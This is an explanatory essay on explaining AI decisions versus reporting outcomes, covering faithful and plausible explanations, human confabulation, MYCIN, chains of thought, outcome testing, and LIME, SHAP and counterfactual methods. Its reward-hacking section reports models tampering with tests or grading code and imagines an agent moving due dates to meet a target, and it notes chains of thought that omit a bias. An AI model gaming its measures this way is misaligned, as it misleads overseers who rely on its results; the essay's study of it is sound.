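# Explaining the Reasoning Behind AI Decisions Versus Reporting Their Outcomes

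## Outcomes, stated reasons and causes

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. An organisation that runs such a system can account for a decision by reporting the result, which is easy, or by also explaining how the system reached it, which is often hard. Most current systems learn from data instead of following a programmer's instructions, and the people who build them frequently cannot tell why a system made a particular decision. Researchers in the field of explainable AI look for ways to find this out and present it to the people who use these systems or are affected by their decisions.

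An AI system can correctly report what it decided but give a reason that did not produce the decision. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about how to deal with this, and their disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing the outcome, the stated reason and the cause.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model calculates a score from her application form, and the lender refuses everyone who scores below 600. She scores 560. The lender writes to tell her that it has refused the loan because her debts are too high.

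An outcome report is a statement of what a system decided or achieved, without how or why. One example is "The application scored 560 and the lender refused it." The figures a lender gives its shareholders, such as the share of applications it approved last year and the share of those loans that went bad, are also outcome reports. A stated reason is the reason that a system or its operator gives for a decision, such as "Her debts are too high." The cause of a decision is a factor that, if different, would have changed the decision. The stated reason may not be the cause, even if nobody lied. For example, a clerk or a second program may have picked "high debt" from a list of standard phrases.

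Anyone with access to the model can check. They put the same application through again with one entry changed and the rest held fixed, and see whether the decision changes. This is a counterfactual test. With invented figures, it might come out like this:

| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As she sent it | 560 | Refused |
| Debt set to zero, all else the same | 580 | Refused |
| Postcode changed to one across town, all else the same | 630 | Approved |

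Her debts lowered her score by 20 points, so the lender's letter has some basis for citing them. But her postcode caused the refusal. The lender would have refused her even if she had owed nothing, and would have given her the loan if she had the same debts and a different address. If she believes the letter, she may spend two years paying off her debts, then apply again and get the same result. A regulator would also want to know about the postcode, since it can stand in for race or income.

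Changing one entry at a time can mislead. Suppose a second applicant scores 510, and his debts and his postcode each lower his score by 60 points. Removing either penalty raises his score to 570, which is still a refusal, so a hasty tester would conclude that neither affected the decision. Removing both raises it to 630, which is enough for approval. The result also depends on what the tester substitutes for the original entry, because the postcode of the next street may score no better than his own. The test can show that the model's score depends on the postcode, but not whether people who live there default more often.

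### Faithful and plausible explanations

The lender's letter is easy to believe but wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match what produced the decision. The letter's explanation, "Your debts are too high", is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation is "You live in the wrong postcode", even though it sounds arbitrary.

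An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. The component gets better at producing what a person would say, but nothing ties its text to the decision. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

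Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so people's verdicts measure plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted words, distrust the others and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to anything the model used.

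Interventions are more informative. In a method called erasure, researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and check whether the model's decision changes, which is the counterfactual test applied to text. Even this assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. In a Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility as a further quality, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. Sun still counts reliable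 measurement of these qualities among the field's difficulties.

### The reasons people give

In people as well as machines, the stated reason for a choice can differ from its cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a small psychology study, run as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

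In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such cues, seeing the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked about their answers, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

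Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position work out a likely reason for such a choice and report it, rather than remembering how they decided. Their report is accurate when the likely reason happens to be the real one. They produce a plausible explanation and mistake it for a faithful one. Psychologists and philosophers call this confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on its everyday forms, distinguishes it from lying because people who confabulate don't intend to deceive.

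The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and none of the studies showed that people could never report accurately. More recent work has found people's reports to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine listed attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between those reports and the weights that a statistical model inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. People were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen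 all their choices. These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, because people expect to weigh things like size and traffic noise when they choose a home, but hardly anyone thinks of a stocking's place on the table as a reason to choose it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, objects that the stocking study tests people's knowledge of the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. That may answer the study's challenge to introspection, but it would not help the loan applicant, who wants to know what caused the decision.

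A model is easier to check than a shopper in one respect, because the lender can run the same application through it any number of times. Researchers can't send a shopper back to the table with no memory of having been there, so the stocking study shows an influence on the group but not which individuals would have chosen differently.

### Programs that could print their rules

The design of some early AI programs nearly guaranteed that their explanations of their own reasoning were faithful. MYCIN, a 1970s research program, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, and its medical judgement consisted of if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that in an early version, a doctor who wondered about one of MYCIN's questions could type "RULE" to see the rule then in use, translated into English.

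*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the later version worked. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types "WHY". The program prints its Rule 037. Earlier steps had established the organism's response to a laboratory stain, its rod shape and its oxygen requirements. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. If the doctor types "HOW" and the number of a premise, the program shows the rule that established it. If the fact came from the doctor, the program answers "You said so". To respond to these commands, the program kept a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not,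 why it had failed.

A system of this kind can report accurately what caused a decision without justifying it. A lender could print a line such as "if the postcode is on list B, subtract 70 points", and the applicant would know the cause but not why the lender thought the rule was a good one. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Sometimes MYCIN asked one question before another only because its builders had typed in the rules in that order.

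### Neural networks and chains of thought

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, contains no such rules to print. It takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through many layers to produce a final figure, such as a credit score. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs fit. If past borrowers in one postcode often failed to repay, training may spread the effect of that postcode over thousands of weights that also handle income, age and debt. The lender could print every weight and still not learn how the model reached a score. "It's just a bunch of numbers", Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which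 develops the Claude language models, acknowledges that a model comes out of training with strategies that are inscrutable to its own developers.

Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, offer something that looks more like MYCIN's printout. Many of them write out their working before they give an answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. Unlike the lender's letter, which came after the decision, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model writes a small piece of text at a time and each piece becomes part of the input for the next.

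A language model's chain of thought shows only part of the computation behind its decision. A lender's model might write two sensible paragraphs about debt and income and still score the application lower for its postcode. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar case, in which five language models favoured female applicants on a loan-approval task without mentioning sex in their reasoning. A chain of thought is therefore only a stated reason until someone tests whether it reflects what caused the decision, and researchers have to measure how often it does.

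### Reward hacking

Outcome reports can also mislead, when a system gets a good result in a way that nobody wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains how this happens. Training reinforces whatever scores well on some measure, and most measures are stand-ins for the real goal. For example, users' ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests stands in for working code. Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend.

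The clearest cases come from programming. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) built tasks with several kinds of shortcuts and ran 13 leading models on them. A model could skip a step meant to verify its work, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with the grading functions. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem is especially acute where a model can write and run code, because this gives it many unintended ways to complete a task.

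The same thing could happen to the lender. Suppose it has an AI agent manage repayments and rewards the agent for reducing late payments, which the agent does by moving the due dates. "Late payments fell by half" would be a correct outcome report, but the lender would be no better off. Likewise, a trading agent's profit looks the same on a balance sheet whether it came from good forecasts or from misleading other traders.

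### Five views and four questions

There are five views on whether and how to explain AI decisions. The first is that tested results are enough, so a lender doesn't need to know how its model works inside if trials show that it predicts defaults accurately and treats groups of applicants fairly. The second is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain each decision afterwards, for example by estimating how many points each entry on the form contributed. Third, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that people can read from the start, though Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is readable also needs checking. Fourth, people who trust language models' chains of thought propose reading them for signs of trouble. Fifth, researchers in interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation, hold that the cause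 must be found in that computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its decision. If they seldom do, reading them is worth little. The second is whether a good result shows that the method was legitimate. Anyone who relies on tested results alone has to assume it does or explain how the tests would catch a bad method. The third is whether seeing the reasoning reveals misconduct. A reader can miss what is wrong even in a complete record, and misconduct can leave no trace in the record. The fourth is what the law requires of the people who run these systems, and how much of that an audit (an examination by someone other than the team that built the system) can check.

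## The view that tested results are enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. People who think tested results are enough would judge AI systems the same way, by how well they do in careful tests for a particular use.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

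The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper that criticises his position, he argued that medical knowledge is uncertain and incomplete, so doctors often cannot say how or why a treatment works, and nobody blames them for this. He concluded that accuracy backed by evidence matters most in an AI system. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using the output of a black box, a system whose workings people cannot follow, if the system has met the standards that drugs and medical devices must meet. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this approach "reliabilism".

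Medicine also has a history of convincing explanations that clinical trials later showed to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. A series of trials showed that they were mistaken. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to protect health. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early after those people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

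A hospital that insists on explanations may also have to accept less accurate results. In a hypothetical case, an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 tumours, and the best model whose reasoning doctors can follow finds 90. Choosing the second model means missing five more tumours in every 100, and anyone who recommends it has to say what patients gain in return.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned the demand for explanations more generally in a 2020 paper. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), she objects that "interpretable" usually means little more than "understandable", which leaves open whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the computation behind it or the justification for it. Describing the computation does not justify the prediction, just as describing a person's firing neurons does not give their reason for an answer. Krishnan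 adds that people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness, and should consider every way of achieving that goal. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, could compare its refusal rates directly.

Krishnan does not claim that her case for abandoning interpretability is decisive. Her comparison with neurons is a convincing argument against offering a printout of a network's weights as an explanation. It is less convincing against a counterfactual test, which could show the refused loan applicant in one line that she was turned down because of her postcode.

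### Explanations that only reassure

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations can make doctors more confident without making patients safer. They object to using a second program to explain a black box's predictions, but not to models that people can understand from the start. The second program fits a simpler formula to the black box's outputs, and the fit cannot be perfect, since a perfect copy would be no different from the black box. A doctor may therefore receive reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, and Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding".

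They also point out that such explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels in a scan may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to account for the difference. If the model makes a mistake, an explanation that only approximates the model can lead investigators to look for the cause in the wrong place.

Some experimental evidence supports their worry. US regulators had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. But the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians failed to catch an AI system's bad advice even when they had an explanation. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the subject, cites evidence that explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise. These findings concern particular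 kinds of explanation, so better ones might still help. But they are a reason not to assume that a doctor who has an explanation will notice the model's errors. The same caution applies when a clinical model cites reasons that had no effect on its answer.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the system predicts. This is close to the counterfactual test, so even these critics of explanation see a use for finding out what a prediction depends on.

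The comparison with medicines overstates how well medical AI has been tested. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug without understanding it can rely on the trials behind the approval. But Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI devices through a procedure that requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

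### The same standard for people and machines

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that such demands may hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Human decision-makers are often wrong about their own motives, like the shoppers who chose stockings by position, but we still let them make decisions.

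Zerilli and colleagues do want AI systems to explain themselves in the way that people do. A judge, for example, justifies a sentence by citing the offence and the defendant's record, not by describing what happened in her own brain. Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", to explanations of a system's internal structure. Their argument therefore supports only part of the view that tested results are enough. In a later paper, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals will often be sufficient if it can track the system's behaviour. The lender's letter about the applicant's debts would not meet that condition.

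People may also apply the stricter standard because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this is why people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges, recruiters and doctors.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that opacity in humans and opacity in AI carry different risks. Hidden human thought processes are fairly stable and similar across people, and we have long experience of them. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. A prejudiced official tends to discriminate in familiar ways, whereas a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill also cites the fear that a powerful AI system might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way that no person would consider.

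Hill's reply applies directly to testing. A bank that hires a loan officer knows a good deal about her before she decides her first case, because she resembles other people. The bank has no comparable background knowledge about a new model, so it has to rely more on the model's test results.

### How outcome tests work

The simplest outcome test uses held-out data. Developers train the model on one part of a collection of past cases, then run it on the rest and compare its predictions with what happened. A model that had only memorised its training cases would do badly.

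Overall accuracy can hide unequal treatment, so testers also compare results across groups. Suppose a lender tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups, and knows who repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid their loans | 800 | 800 |
| Repaid, and the model would approve them | 760 | 700 |
| Defaulted, and the model would approve them | 80 | 20 |
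| Predictions that were correct | 88% | 88% |
| Share the model would approve | 84% | 72% |
| Share of good borrowers it would refuse | 5% | 12.5% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, and the groups repay equally often, but a reliable borrower in group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lender can discover this by comparing outcomes, without examining how the model works. If the two groups live in different parts of town, the comparison might reveal the effect of the postcode penalty, but it would not show that the postcode was responsible.

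Testers have to decide which rates to compare, since common definitions of fairness can conflict. The lender also has repayment data only for people it lent to, so the test doesn't cover applicants the lender turned away in the past.

A held-out test measures how the model performs on its own, but a hospital needs to know what happens when doctors use it. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to doctors who have the system or to doctors who work as usual, then compare the patients' health. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence that the system caused it. The researchers don't need to know how the system works, just as a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows its mechanism.

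### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the lender examines 3,000 decisions and finds that none broke its rules. The true violation rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

Call the true rate p, and assume that the cases are independent. The chance that a single case is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

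(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly:

p ≈ 3/n

The bound for 3,000 clean cases is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the lender's model broke the rules more often than once in 1,000 decisions, it would have less than a 5% chance of producing no violations in 3,000 cases. The test could easily miss a lower rate. A model that broke the rules once in 2,000 decisions would have about a 22% chance of producing no violations.

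Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many decisions the lender makes and how much harm a violation does. At a million decisions a year, a rate just under the bound would mean nearly 1,000 violations. The lender would need to test about three million cases without finding a violation to bring the bound down to one in a million. Testing therefore protects much better against common, modest failures than against rare disasters.

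The cases also have to be independent. If the 3,000 cases were 100 applications that the lender had put through 30 times each, and the model always gave the same answer to the same application, n would be 100 and the bound would be about 3%.

Future cases must also resemble the tested ones, and a violation must be visible in what the testers measured. A lender that tested its model during a boom may learn little about how it will behave in a recession. A lender that checked only whether its borrowers repaid would never see the postcode penalty. Similarly, a trading agent's profits would look just as good if it had manipulated the market.

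The calculation can also account for the second condition. If the testers' checks catch half of the violations, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they catch one in ten, it rises to 30/n, or 1% for 3,000 clean cases. If they cannot catch any, no number of clean cases gives a bound.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A model can also pass its tests by relying on patterns that do not hold elsewhere. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained neural networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that such models did well on held-out images from the collection they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Real signs of disease should look much the same across hospitals, so the researchers concluded that the models were probably using features peculiar to the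 source of the images. They expected fewer such shortcuts in models trained on a second collection, whose images all came from one region, but these models also did well on images from their own collection and badly on images from outside it.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar result for models that had to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia. The researchers had removed several giveaways, such as large age differences between the two sets of patients, but the models still used others. The paper suggests that very ill patients may lie down for an X-ray while others stand, and that a hospital may keep one machine for its COVID-19 ward. A network could then score well by recognising the patient's posture or the machine.

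The held-out test did not reveal the problem because the held-out images contained the same giveaways as the training images. Each X-ray was new to the model, but the first condition still failed as soon as the model was used at another hospital.

Defenders of testing can reply that a better test exposed the shortcut. Researchers found it by trying the models on images from elsewhere, which was already an established method. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to assess how well models carried over between hospital systems. On this view, people should test a model in as many places as possible before relying on it, and keep testing afterwards. Defenders could also cite the Michigan result to argue that a doctor with an explanation might still have missed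 the shortcut.

This is a reasonable reply, but wider testing finds a shortcut only if the new cases include ones where the shortcut fails. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients lying down, adding more hospitals will not expose a model that relies on posture, and the errors will appear when practice changes. Testers who knew what the model was using could vary it deliberately, so some knowledge of what causes its decisions improves outcome tests. As a partial remedy, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* recommends that researchers routinely report details of the patients, hospitals and image processing behind a dataset, so that medical experts can predict where shortcuts are likely.

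### Decisions that call for reasons

Even a model that passed every test might not give people everything they need. Holm discusses a breast cancer patient whose doctor consults an opaque system about treatment. The system ranks the removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. The doctor may have good reason to believe the ranking is accurate, but cannot tell the patient why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives, and the patient has to weigh the operation against her own values. Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough, but argues that it falls short when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

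*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Babic and colleagues make their own exception for decisions about who gets scarce treatment. They imagine a system that allocates a limited number of dialysis machines by predicting the extent of patients' kidney damage. A patient who is denied a machine has a claim to know the rule and to know that it was the same for everyone. *“Just” accuracy?* objects to London's position on the same ground. For such decisions, Babic and colleagues would use a model that people can understand from the outset, with procedures and reasons settled in advance, even if it is less accurate.

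## The view that a decision can be explained after the fact

Many organisations that must give people reasons for their decisions already use models that nobody can understand. Supporters of after-the-fact explanation would keep these models and use separate methods to work out which parts of the input mattered to a decision. Some of these methods only require running inputs through the model, so an outsider could use them without seeing its weights.

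### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, just as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior near that case.

Suppose a model sorts messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain how the model classified one message, LIME first describes the message as a list of words, each present or absent. It then makes thousands of copies, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs every copy through the model to get a probability. Finally, it fits a formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The formula uses only a few words, perhaps six or ten, so that a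 person can take in the list. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fitting. LIME looks for the amounts that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it and g(z) is the simple formula's output. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original. Whoever runs LIME chooses σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance and so how large a region the formula describes.

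Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME's lists included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these words, did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who relied on the held-out test would have chosen the wrong model. People hired online with no expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better model when they saw explanations from both.

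This is useful evidence against relying on test results alone, because LIME exposed the fault using the original messages, while a tester would have needed the web pages to discover it.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all taken a machine-learning course, and snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant. The clinicians in the Michigan study, who missed an AI system's bad advice despite having explanations, faced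 a harder task.

Neither experiment directly measured whether LIME's explanations were faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this separately, using models that relied on at most ten words for any decision, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words. However, these models were simple enough for people to understand without LIME, and the result may not carry over to more complex models.

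LIME's inventors acknowledged that it can also fail. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches can express that. If the model behaves erratically even close to the case in question, no simple formula will fit. The inventors proposed measuring how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the procedure has several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. One obvious source is the random choice of copies, so two runs can explain the same decision differently. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because distant copies count for little. Rudin objects to such approximations as part of her case for models that people can read.

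### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a jointly earned sum among the people who earned it. SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one person and its average output, and divides it among the pieces of information the model was given about that person.

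Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant an approval probability, using only income and debt. With invented figures, one applicant's results are as follows:

| What is known about the applicant | Average approval probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.40 |
| Debt | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.10 |

The first figure is the average over all applicants, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. The last figure is the model's output for this applicant. Together, her income and debt lower the probability by 0.40, and SHAP must divide that fall between them.

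The effect of each entry depends on the order in which they are added. If income comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, and debt then lowers it from 0.40 to 0.10. If debt comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.30, and income then lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
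| Income, then debt | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two averages add up to −0.40, the whole of the fall.

For a form with M entries, the contribution of entry i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of entries that leaves out i, |S| is the number of entries in the set, and v(S) is the average output when only those entries are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i. With two entries, both fractions are one half. With 30 entries, there are over a billion sets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the answer from a sample.

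Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a theorem about explanations that add up a contribution from each entry. They prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions, added to the base value, must equal the model's output. An entry missing from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that an entry's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other entries are, its contribution must not fall. LIME does not meet all three with its usual settings, but Lundberg and Lee show that its fitting procedure would produce Shapley values if it used a particular set of weights.

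The theorem does not settle how to calculate the averages, and the choice of method can change the explanation. Suppose a different model uses only postcode. It gives everyone east of the river 0.90 and everyone west of it 0.10, and half of all applicants live on each side. Three quarters of low-income applicants live in the west, so their average is 0.30. For a low-income applicant from the west, SHAP attributes −0.30 to postcode and −0.10 to income. Income gets a share, although the model never uses it, because it helps to predict where people live.

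Lundberg and Lee also describe a shortcut that treats the entries as independent. It fills in the unknown postcode from the whole population, whatever the applicant's income. Income then gets zero and postcode gets −0.40, which describes this model better. But the shortcut can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may mean little. A lender that reports SHAP values should therefore also report how it calculated the averages.

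### What SHAP values show about cause

The applicant's SHAP values, −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt, describe how the model's output for her differs from the average. They do not establish which entry caused the refusal, because the calculation ignores the cut-off for approval. Suppose that she would score 0.40 with a typical debt and her own income, and 0.30 with a typical income and her own debt. Whether either change would get her the loan depends on the cut-off:

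| Cut-off for approval | Typical debt, own income | Typical income, own debt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Approved | Approved |
| 0.35 | Approved | Refused |
| 0.45 | Refused | Refused |

Her SHAP values are the same in every row, but the changes that would reverse the decision depend on the cut-off. At 0.25, changing either her debt or her income would be enough. At 0.35, changing her debt would be enough, but changing only her income would not. At 0.45, she would need to change both. A letter that named debt as the main reason would be good advice at 0.35 but incomplete at 0.45. At 0.25, it would leave out that a typical income would also have been enough.

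SHAP values, like counterfactual tests, cannot show what causes what outside the model. They cannot establish what would happen if this applicant found a better-paid job, which might also change her address and length of employment. Lundberg and Lee offered SHAP as a way to interpret a model's predictions, so this is an objection to how people use the method, not to the method itself.

### Counterfactual explanations

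An applicant refused a loan may care less about how much each factor contributed to the refusal than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her that directly. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

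To produce one, a computer searches for the smallest change to the input that gives the desired output. Whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the data, this search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the applicant's data x to find a new version x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the gap between the model's output, f(x′), and the desired output, y′. The second is the distance between the new data and the old. The search starts with a small λ and increases it until the output is close enough to the target.

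The results depend heavily on how the searcher measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they squared the changes and added them up, the search tended to alter grade averages, which span a much smaller range than exam scores. For one white student, it produced a grade average of −1.6. When they instead divided each change by how much that input typically varies and added up the results without squaring them, the search left every student's grade average alone and changed the exam score, along with race for the black students. This second measure tends to produce explanations with only a few changes, which are easier to understand.

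The counterfactuals showed that the network in this experiment was biased against black students. According to one black student's explanation, the student would have received an average prediction if their exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and their recorded race had been white. The white students' explanations mentioned only exam scores. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, one that doesn't change race is not evidence that race had no effect. Likewise, the lender in the first example could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, even if her postcode also affected the decision. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis rather than explanations of individual decisions.

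A counterfactual explanation avoids one of the objections to LIME because it does not approximate the model. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the changed application. But the explanation is incomplete, since several different changes may reverse the same decision. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, chosen partly by what those people can realistically change.

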